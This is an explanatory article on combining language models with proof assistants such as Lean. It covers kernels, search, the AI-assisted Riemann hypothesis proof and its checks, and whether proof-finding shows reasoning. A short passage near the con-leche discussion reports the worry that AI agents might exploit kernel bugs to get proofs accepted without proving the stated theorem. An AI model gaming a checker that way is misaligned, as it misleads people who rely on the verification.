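# Learned models with symbolic search in mathematics: checkable proofs and the question of general reasoning

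## Proof assistants, learned models and how they are combined

Some AI systems prove mathematical theorems by combining a neural network with symbolic software. The neural network, a program that learns from examples, proposes steps of a proof. The symbolic software applies explicit logical rules to search for a proof or check one. Such combinations have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, and have also been used on open problems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that in early 2026 a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and the proof-checking software Lean to solve a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years.

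For a long time, people used different programs to find proofs and to verify them. According to the Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, programs that search for proofs favor speed and power, often over guaranteed correctness. Those that verify proofs require a justification for every step, down to the axioms, which usually means far more work for their users.

### A proof that a machine can check

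A formal proof is written in an artificial language with exact rules, and every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by a specified rule of inference. A proof assistant is software that lets people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs in such a language and checks them mechanically. The most widely used is Lean, according to the Simons Foundation. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to a 2026 university lecture, *Introduction to Lean*, its shared library, Mathlib, holds about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them.

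The proof that the sum of two even integers is even takes one line on paper. If a = s + s and b = t + t, then a + b = (s + t) + (s + t). The Lean version below adapts an example from Zuse Institute Berlin (2024).

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_evens (a : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (b : ℤ) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
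  ring
```

The statement comes before the word `by`. It introduces two integers a and b, gives the names `ha` and `hb` to the hypotheses that they are even, and puts the claim after the colon. In Mathlib, "n is even" means that n = r + r for some r.

The five lines after `by` are tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. The goals still to be proved, with the hypotheses available at that point, make up the proof state, and Lean displays it after every tactic:

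| Tactic | Hypotheses afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `ha : Even a`, `hb : Even b` | `Even (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha` | `hs : a = s + s`, `hb : Even b` | `Even (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb` | `hs : a = s + s`, `ht : b = t + t` | `Even (a + b)` |
| `use s + t` | unchanged | `a + b = s + t + (s + t)` |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | unchanged | `s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)` |
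| `ring` | | no goals left |

The two `obtain` lines unpack the hypotheses. If a is even, it is twice some number, which the proof can call s, and likewise b is twice some number t. The tactic `use` supplies the number that the goal requires. Then `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces a and b with what they equal, and `ring` proves the remaining identity by ordinary algebra. Most of these lines are close to routine, but the `use` line needs something like an idea, because any integer expression could follow `use` and the proof needs one that works, here s + t.

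Lean relies on its kernel, not on the tactics, to ensure that a proof is correct. Each tactic is a program that builds part of a proof term, a complete expression of the proof in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks every inference in that term. For the theorem above, the term is a function that takes two pairs: the number s with a proof that a = s + s, and the number t with a proof that b = t + t. It returns a third pair, the number s + t with a proof that a + b is its double. If a bug in `ring` produced a wrong term, the kernel would reject it, so the worst outcome of such a bug, according to the Lean reference manual, is a confusing error message. This design, in which only the kernel has to be trusted, is called the de Bruijn criterion. According to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, the kernel is small enough that developers can write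 their own and check the same proofs independently.

The kernel therefore applies the same test to every proof, whether a person, a search program or an unreliable neural network wrote the tactics.

### What the model, the search and the training contribute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some text x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and by choosing tokens one after another it produces a longer text y. The probability of the whole is a product:

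p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If x is a proof state and y is a single tactic, the model ranks possible next steps. If x is the statement of a theorem and y is a full list of tactics, the model drafts whole proofs. In both cases, the output is a guess about what tends to work, based on the proofs and other text in the training data, and the formula does not guarantee that the guess is valid.

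Symbolic search systematically explores possible inferences using explicit rules. Every step is legal, and the search can return to options it passed over. Its weakness is the number of options. With 30 applicable moves at each point, there are 30¹⁰ sequences of ten moves, about 590 trillion. If a model can narrow the 30 moves to four, usually including the right one, about a million sequences remain. A step like `use s + t` is even harder for unaided search because there are infinitely many possible expressions. There, a model can help by generating a plausible candidate instead of just narrowing a list.

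Reinforcement learning is a way of training by trial and reward. The model makes an attempt, receives a number that scores it, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. For formal proofs the score can be very simple: r(y) = 1 if Lean accepts the proof y, and 0 if not. Training then aims to raise

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y | x) · r(y), summed over all possible attempts y,

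where θ stands for the model's parameters. With this reward, J is just the probability that a single attempt passes. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt moves the parameters in the direction r(y) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x), the direction that makes a successful y more likely. A failed attempt has r(y) = 0 and contributes nothing.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) calls the proof checker an ideal reward signal because its feedback is "binary, automatic, and deterministic". No person has to grade the attempts. With this reward, however, a model that fails every attempt at a theorem receives a total update of zero and learns nothing from it, no matter how many attempts it makes.

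### Three ways of combining them

The simplest arrangement to picture pairs a deduction engine with a model that suggests additions. The engine starts from given facts and applies its rules until they yield nothing new. This can prove many results in plane geometry, but the engine can only derive facts about points already in the figure, and many proofs need a new one. To show that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, a schoolbook proof adds the midpoint M of BC. The triangles ABM and ACM then have the same three side lengths, and so the same angles. M is an auxiliary construction, an object that is not in the original problem but is added to prove the result.

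*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes how AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, alternates between a deduction engine and a language model. The engine derives all it can from the figure. If the desired conclusion is not among the results, the language model proposes an auxiliary point, and the engine starts again with the larger figure. This method requires an engine built specifically for the subject and a large supply of artificial training problems. Ju and Dong expect such systems to need substantial modification before they work in other areas of mathematics.

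A model can instead guide a search over a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. The search succeeds when it reaches a state with no goals left. In the example above, after the two `obtain` lines, a model might give `use s + t` a probability of 0.5, `use s` 0.3 and `exact hs` 0.2. Lean rejects `exact hs` at once, because the hypothesis `hs` is not the goal. Lean accepts `use s`, but the new goal is a + b = s + s, which is false unless b is zero. A search that follows this branch gets no error message for the mistake and can only run out of tactics to try and back up.

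In a best-first search, the program always continues from the most promising state found so far. One natural measure of promise is the probability of the route to that state, or equivalently the sum of its logarithms:

log p(t₁ | s₀) + log p(t₂ | s₁) + … + log p(tₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where s₀, s₁, … are here the successive proof states and t₁, t₂, … the tactics between them. Some systems add an estimate of how provable a state looks. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, has a single network that outputs both tactics and such estimates. Ju and Dong count two strengths of this approach: it tries several tactics at each state, and it can merge routes that arrive at the same one. Against that, the search is slow, and it depends on an efficient connection to the proof assistant at every step.

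In the remaining arrangement, a general-purpose language model writes proofs and calls the checker as a tool. It drafts a Lean file, runs Lean on it, edits the file in response to the error messages and runs Lean again. It may first work out an argument in prose or look up lemmas in Mathlib. It can also leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean provisionally accepts with a warning, and fill the gap later. Numina-Lean-Agent, one of Ju and Dong's examples, combines Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an interface to Lean, a theorem search engine, a program that drafts informal proofs and a second language model for advice. It solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates.

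Here it is harder to say where the search is, because no separate program keeps a tree of states and the model chooses what to try next. Only the kernel and the automation inside tactics such as `ring` remain symbolic. Even when a model writes complete proofs with no feedback, running it many times is a crude kind of search. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, a specialised prover (a model trained mainly to produce formal proofs), attempted its hardest problems up to 25,600 times. Writing a whole proof without feedback is fast, but Ju and Dong point out that an early error spoils everything after it, because the model never receives the intermediate proof states. Calling the checker along the way remedies this problem.

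### History: from the Logic Theorist to GPT-f

In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to run a decision procedure for statements about adding integers. It performed poorly, and Davis later said its great triumph was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, was more ambitious. It was applied to *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic, and it produced its first proof on a machine in August 1956. In 1957 they reported that it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. The program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. It searched for a known theorem that would match this goal when expressions were substituted for its variables. If it found none, it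 searched for a known theorem of the form "p implies the goal" and took p as a new subproblem, or it tried to link two implications into a chain. For each theorem it could use all the earlier ones in the book, including those it had failed to prove.

Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, got two versions of the Logic Theorist running. The original 1956 code had only ever been executed by hand, with Simon's family and students acting out its parts. After repairs, it proves 40 of the 52 theorems. As published, it could report that it had found a proof but could not print one. A teaching version from 1963 has a more serious defect. Its chaining rule is wrong, so some of its output may not be valid proof. The same program searched for a proof and decided whether it had found one. Using a separate proof-checking kernel removes this kind of failure.

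Better symbolic methods followed, including John Alan Robinson's resolution rule of 1965 and Wen-Tsun Wu's translation of geometry into algebraic equations. Ju and Dong write that most of these methods were hindered because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Neural networks offered a way to choose among the paths. Holophrasm (2016), one of the earliest systems to use them this way, had three networks to select useful theorems, propose expressions to substitute for variables and estimate whether a goal was provable. Many later systems treated the choice of a tactic as classification, picking one entry from a fixed list.

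GPT-f, which OpenAI presented in 2020, treated a proof step as text. A Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, generated each step token by token, and a best-first search assembled the steps into proofs. A model of this type can generate an expression such as s + t without selecting it from a list.

### Two questions

The kernel checks only whether the proof is correct. The decisive step may have come from the network, from a search that tried thousands of alternatives, from an algebraic procedure inside a tactic, or from the person who stated the problem in a convenient form. A correct proof therefore does not show whether the learned component can reason soundly about unfamiliar problems and in subjects that have no proof checker, or has a narrower skill that is useful only where a checker rejects its mistakes.

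The other question is what a learned component needs in order to improve by learning from its own outputs. A model with access to a kernel can generate unlimited attempts and have each one checked reliably without human help. But it learns nothing from problems it never solves, it needs a supply of problems at the right difficulty, and most fields have no equivalent of the kernel.

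## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it leaves open

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined proof in a way that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. As Nesterov (2026) restates it in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. A program can check such a list without understanding it by comparing each entry with the axioms and, if none matches, searching the earlier entries for a pair that justifies it. Lean's logic has richer rules, and its proofs are terms instead of lists, but its kernel works on the same principle.

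Verifiability then has an exact meaning. There is a program, Check, that takes a formal statement S and a candidate proof π, and

Check(S, π) = accept only if π derives S from the axioms.

Check's inputs do not include where π came from. A rejection means only that this π fails, and a different one may succeed. In practice, a checker can also stop without accepting or rejecting π, for example when a computation exceeds its step limit. Check also does not make π easier to find.

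Acceptance by a kernel answers only one of four questions that a reader might have about a proof:

- Are the inferences valid? The kernel decides this.
- Which axioms does the proof use? Lean allows a file to declare new axioms, so an author could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, which the kernel would accept. A separate command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends.
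- Does the formal statement mean what people intended? According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean cannot establish this. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions under it.
- Does anyone understand the proof? The kernel's verdict has no bearing on this.

Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, divides a journal referee's work in a similar way, but also includes assessing the significance of the result and the credit for it. According to Fukui, a proof assistant fully checks correctness and partly checks that a theorem means what its author claims, but does none of the referee's other work.

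### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

All four questions arose together on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, and it matters because the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's release also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to ζ and which number theorists use to study primes in arithmetic progressions.

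The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to referee. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

Lean's manual recommends its strictest checks for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it puts in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, each rebuilt the proof on university computers and published the results:

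| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing pieces and tactics that fail | All 175,187 compile without errors |
| List the axioms | Unproved assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Replay every file through the kernel | Code that bypassed the kernel during compilation | All 175,187 accepted |
| Run nanoda, an independently written kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel | 1,484,729 declarations checked, no errors |
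| Compare the theorem with a separate file that holds only the statement | A theorem with the right name and the wrong content | Exact match |

Sutherland's nanoda run took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Two other checkers, in the versions then bundled with Lean, stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. A newer version of one of them accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes.

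Lean's three axioms are ordinary mathematics. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty. The third, about quotients, allows a proof to treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that a close relative of Lean's type theory translates into standard set theory, plus an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in that related theory would therefore be a contradiction in a mild extension of the set theory mathematicians already use.

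On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Several programs had checked that file, which contains no executable code that could interfere with the checks.

Four days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through two builds of Lean's kernel and four other checkers. All six accepted it, and the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem.

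### Reading the statement

None of these programs can tell whether the theorem deserves its name. For that, people have to read the formal statement, which for ζ is short. It ranges over all complex numbers s and has four clauses:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of ζ, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6, …, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1; |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

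The statement was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, and specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) recounts that the first version lacked the clause s ≠ 1, a problem that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but in Lean every function has a value everywhere, so the library's construction assigns one there by accident. If that value had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the library's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.98, so the omission did no harm.

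The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release itself, and a statement needs closer checking when the author of the proof also chose it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. One statement is that any zero whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. "Strictly" is needed because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. Even identical text can differ in meaning if the library definitions it relies on change. The original proof and the short one use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones had changed.

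Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example of a bad formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless formal version says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

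The damage from such a slip depends on whether it makes the statement false or weaker than intended. If the statement is false, the kernel will accept no proof of it, and the repeated failures may lead someone to the mistake. But a system that also looks for disproofs would find one immediately, and could wrongly report that it had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. If the statement is weaker than intended, a proof compiles with no sign of the error.

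The Lean code that accompanies a paper may not state the paper's main theorem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who heard only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would have wrongly concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

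### Specification, regress and utility

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, and that mechanical verification cannot replace that process. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts and raise three objections.

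A kernel can check only formal statements, so someone must first translate the problem into formal language. DeMillo and Lipton add that the formal version of an open problem is a large and delicate piece of software, and that a model may misread the problem while writing it, which would lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Their historical example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where V − E + F is 0, and for a cube with a cavity inside, where it is 4. Mathematicians took another century to define the solids for which the formula holds.

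Software cannot entirely remove this problem, for a reason that *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calls the "grounding regress". To check mechanically that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q, one needs a formal version of Q, S′, to compare it with. But one can also doubt whether S′ captures Q. At some point a person has to judge that a formal statement means the same thing as the informal question.

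The premise that specifications are large and delicate is less secure, because specifications vary so much in size. The one for the Riemann hypothesis adds four clauses to a well-vetted library. For the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, a proposed formal statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, according to Buzzard. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized with AI, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The objection has real force in such cases but very little for the Riemann hypothesis. Euler's formula is also an odd example for DeMillo and Lipton to choose. If the definition of a polyhedron includes the picture frame, the formula is false and a sound kernel would reject every proof of it, so formalization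 would have exposed the fault that took a century to repair.

Their regress objection is that the checker also needs checking. To accept a Lean proof, they write, one must trust the language model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel, all of which are fallible software. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that inspecting a program is not enough if the tools that compile it are corrupt. They also have recent evidence. In 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and nanoda also failed to catch it. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one false lemma in a shared library could be used to prove any number of false theorems.

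Nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, because Check receives only the statement and the proof. The model's translation of the statement does matter, but this is the specification problem again, and a person can read the translated statement.

The kernel bugs were real, and Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. In response, Lean's developers now include four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory, which excludes programming mistakes in the checker. This is a better answer than adding independent programs because, as the Collatz episode showed, two programs can miss the same error. A bug in the compiler could still corrupt con-leche, so Joachim Breitner, who supervised its development, had AI translate it into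 Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. An error would now have to affect two unrelated compilers in the same way to go unnoticed. These two verified kernels were among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Even a machine-checked proof requires some trust in the checker and in the assumptions behind it. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. DeMillo and Lipton are right that this regress never ends in absolute certainty, but machine checking should be compared with checking by people. Fukui recalls that the referees of Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, gave up at "99% certain", and that Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after it appeared. Mistakes in a kernel are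 also easier to recover from. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so once programmers have fixed a bug, they can soon find out whether anything in the library depended on it.

Some people worried that AI systems might exploit kernel bugs instead of proving what they were asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reported not having seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone told it to.

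In their utility objection, DeMillo and Lipton grant a perfect specification and a flawless checker, then ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. They argue that a proof is valuable because other people learn its techniques and apply them elsewhere. In their view, a machine proof is unreadable and conveys only a single bit, verified or not verified, so its utility is "effectively zero".

The conclusion depends on the premise that a proof is valuable only for its techniques, which is hard to accept because people also use theorems because they are true. For instance, Gary Miller's 1976 primality test was guaranteed to be fast and correct only on the assumption of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and that guarantee no longer needs the assumption. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this objection, saying that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses and that interesting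 conditional results stay interesting whether or not the condition holds. That may be true of the ideas in them, but someone who wants to rely on a result needs to know whether its condition holds. Hales, who led the formalization of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a single trustworthy bit matters a good deal to someone with that outlook.

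DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for interesting theorems formal provers will keep reporting failure without showing mathematicians why. The experience of Fukui, a psychiatrist and amateur mathematician, contradicts this. He believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted the proof and suggested Lean. To formalize the last step, Fukui had to add a hypothesis that his sixty-page manuscript had passed over. The manuscript had argued that certain polynomials are not perfect squares, but the proof needed the stronger claim that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean accepted the theorem with the missing claim as a hypothesis, and Fukui had found the exact gap in his argument.

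### Authority and understanding

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He starts from Descartes' idea that to know something, one must have tried to doubt it and failed. He argues that mathematicians can meet this standard better than most people because their objects are abstract and they can work through every step in their own heads. Lean automates the sceptic's role of resisting each claim until compelled to accept it, but someone who reads only the result has not done any doubting and is trusting the software.

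This seems to describe the reader's position correctly, but it may not be a special weakness of formal proofs, because mathematicians already take a great deal on authority. Fukui points out that no referee ever read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over hundreds of articles. Lean's authority is also unusual in that a doubter can repeat the check, though this can take a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and could finish only on a 96-core machine that the company lent him. Sutherland posted a file for the Riemann hypothesis that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can check without compiling anything.

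Repeating a computation is different from following an argument, and this difference is central to De Toffoli and Duede's case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They grant that mathematicians constantly rely on each other's work. But they hold that a proof is special because a reader could in principle verify it alone, without trusting anyone, and for this the proof has to be intelligible and shareable. A formal certificate provides a kind of certainty, but no insight that one mathematician can pass on to another. Nesterov similarly contrasts the formal definition of proof with actual practice. Mathematicians have long cited Hilbert's definition when they boast of objective truth, Nesterov writes, but to his knowledge nobody has ever submitted an article that strictly follows it.

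Whether one person can check a proof alone "in principle" is a matter of degree. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading Alpöge's 17 million lines would take more than sixteen years without a day off. The 76,000 lines of the short version would take less than a month, although reading a line of Lean falls far short of understanding why it is there. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), on another large AI-assisted project, similarly concludes that no single person can read and check such output from end to end without a great deal of help.

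Part of the disagreement is about the word "proof". The Riemann hypothesis has a proof by Hilbert's definition, but still awaits one if a proof must be intelligible. It is known to be true either way. Critics can fairly claim that something mathematicians want is missing, and the practical question is whether mathematicians can get it afterwards.

Rubinstein's unfinished reader's guide is the best evidence on this so far. A 164-page version appeared the day after Alpöge's release, and a 265-page version the day after that. Rubinstein wrote it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems to present the argument for ζ in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from known theorems. It also works out the simplest case of the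 construction in full. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so the inequality itself remains unproved in the guide.

In two days, one mathematician with AI assistance recovered the outline of an argument that had existed only as code. This is evidence against the claim that a machine proof is a dead end. It does not yet show that people can recover the whole argument, because the hardest part has not been written up. Even a finished text would be only a step towards mathematicians being able to use the method elsewhere. Fukui calls the remaining gap an "understanding debt". On November 24, three other mathematicians proposed an open collaboration with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. The repository of the short version carries a note that no mathematician has read that version through.

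The short version also shows how little a certificate reveals about where a proof came from. The checker accepted both developments, with the same three axioms, although one is more than a hundred times as long as the other. Doubts about Claude's reliability therefore do not affect the theorem, and the certificate is no evidence that Claude reasoned its way to the proof.

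## The argument from finding proofs to reasoning

Since a kernel's verdict does not show how a system came by a proof, a case for reasoning has to start from the finding. The simplest version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system finds proofs of theorems it has not seen before.
2. Finding such proofs takes reasoning.
3. So the system reasons.

The conclusion follows if "reasoning" means the same thing throughout. Often it doesn't, because people use the word for at least three abilities.

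The least demanding sense of reasoning is *valid inference*, drawing conclusions that follow from what came before. The tactic `ring` can do this. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) quotes Kurt Gödel's remark in a 1933 lecture that someone who knew nothing about mathematics could apply formal rules of inference.

*Purposeful choice* means picking a step because of what it contributes to the goal. In the proof about even numbers, the line `use s + t` works because a + b is twice s + t. If the goal were instead to prove that a − b is even, a system that chooses purposefully would write `use s - t`, whereas a system that writes s + t because proofs about even numbers usually contain it would get stuck.

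*General reasoning* is purposeful choice on unfamiliar problems in many domains, including those that have no proof checker.

People who cite proofs as evidence usually want to draw a conclusion about general reasoning, and some think mathematics is enough to support it. Asperti and colleagues quote the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who holds that mathematical reasoning is "about reasoning in general". But by Szegedy's standard, the system should be able to reason about any area of mathematics, or learn to. Asperti and colleagues also cite Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who accepts that AI can match human creativity in "some small corner of science or art" but considers matching it in general a different matter. A system that proves only theorems of plane geometry fits Boden's description of success in a small corner and falls well short of Szegedy's standard.

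### Finding proofs without reasoning

A program could write out every possible text in order of length and pass each one to the kernel as a candidate proof of a given statement. A formal proof is a finite text, so with unlimited time the program would prove any provable statement, including those nobody has thought of yet. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever. The program makes no purposeful choices, so the second premise, taken literally, is false.

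Trying every possible text would take too long to be practical. The five tactic lines about even numbers come to about 70 characters, and with 100 possible characters, there are 100⁷⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰ texts of that length. A defender of the argument can therefore fall back on the weaker premise that finding new proofs *with realistic resources* takes reasoning.

A different thought experiment challenges the weaker premise. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every such conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine converses as sensibly as a person, but Block concludes that it has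 "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

The mathematical equivalent is a table that lists a proof beside every theorem up to some length. Looking up a theorem in it gives a proof on the first attempt and involves no choices.

Such a machine would be absurdly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition of intelligence. The argument about provers concerns real machines, so size matters, and no real prover stores a proof of everything. But a model trained on a large share of the proofs people have written might often need only to recall a similar proof and adjust it.

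The first premise is supposed to exclude this by requiring theorems the system has not seen. But a theorem can be new and still very close to an old one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes a table that responds to an unfamiliar input with the entry for the most similar stored input. It can handle new inputs if they are close enough to stored ones. In Chollet's view, even this table could master any task for which people can generate unlimited training data. Artificial geometry problems are data of that kind, so "unseen" in the first premise has to mean more than "not in the training set".

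Block uses the lookup machine to argue that intelligence depends partly on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If the reply is right, sufficiently varied test problems could settle whether a prover reasons. If Block is right, researchers also have to examine how the prover gets its answers.

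### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a proof has 15 steps, and at each step there are 20 candidate tactics, of which one is right. There are 20¹⁵ sequences, about 3.3 × 10¹⁹. A program that picks tactics at random, and learns only at the end whether it has succeeded, needs that many attempts on average. Now let a model give the right tactic a probability of one half at every step. A whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, so the average falls to about 33,000 attempts. In general, if pᵢ is the probability of the right tactic at step i,

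average number of attempts = 1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p₁₅).

| Probability of the right tactic at each step | Average attempts | Time at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 (random choice) | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | about a trillion years |
| 1/10 | 10¹⁵ | about 32 million years |
| 1/2 | 32,768 | about 9 hours |
| 9/10 | about 5 | about 5 seconds |

A model that is wrong half the time at every step still shortens the search by a factor of 10¹⁵. The number of attempts a system made therefore matters. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. With 25,600 attempts, the number Goedel-Prover made on its hardest problems, this model would have about a 54% chance of finding this 15-step proof. Random choice would have a chance of less than one in a quadrillion.

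The calculation assumes that a theorem has only one proof and, more importantly, that the search gets no feedback before the end. Many theorems have more than one proof, which makes random search easier. If a program could recognize the right tactic as soon as it tried it, random choice would need only about 20 × 15 = 300 tries. Lean gives less help than that, because it rejects illegal tactics but accepts legal, useless ones such as `use s` in the earlier example. Still, the better a search program can measure progress, the less credit the model's suggestions deserve, although in AlphaProof the same network both suggests tactics and estimates progress.

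If a system finds long proofs in few attempts, something in it is selecting steps well, but this could be memory. A lookup table that stores the proof gives every correct step a probability of 1, which is the best possible score. A low number of attempts therefore rules out blind enumeration but not lookup. To rule out both, the system has to find proofs in few attempts on problems far from anything in its training data.

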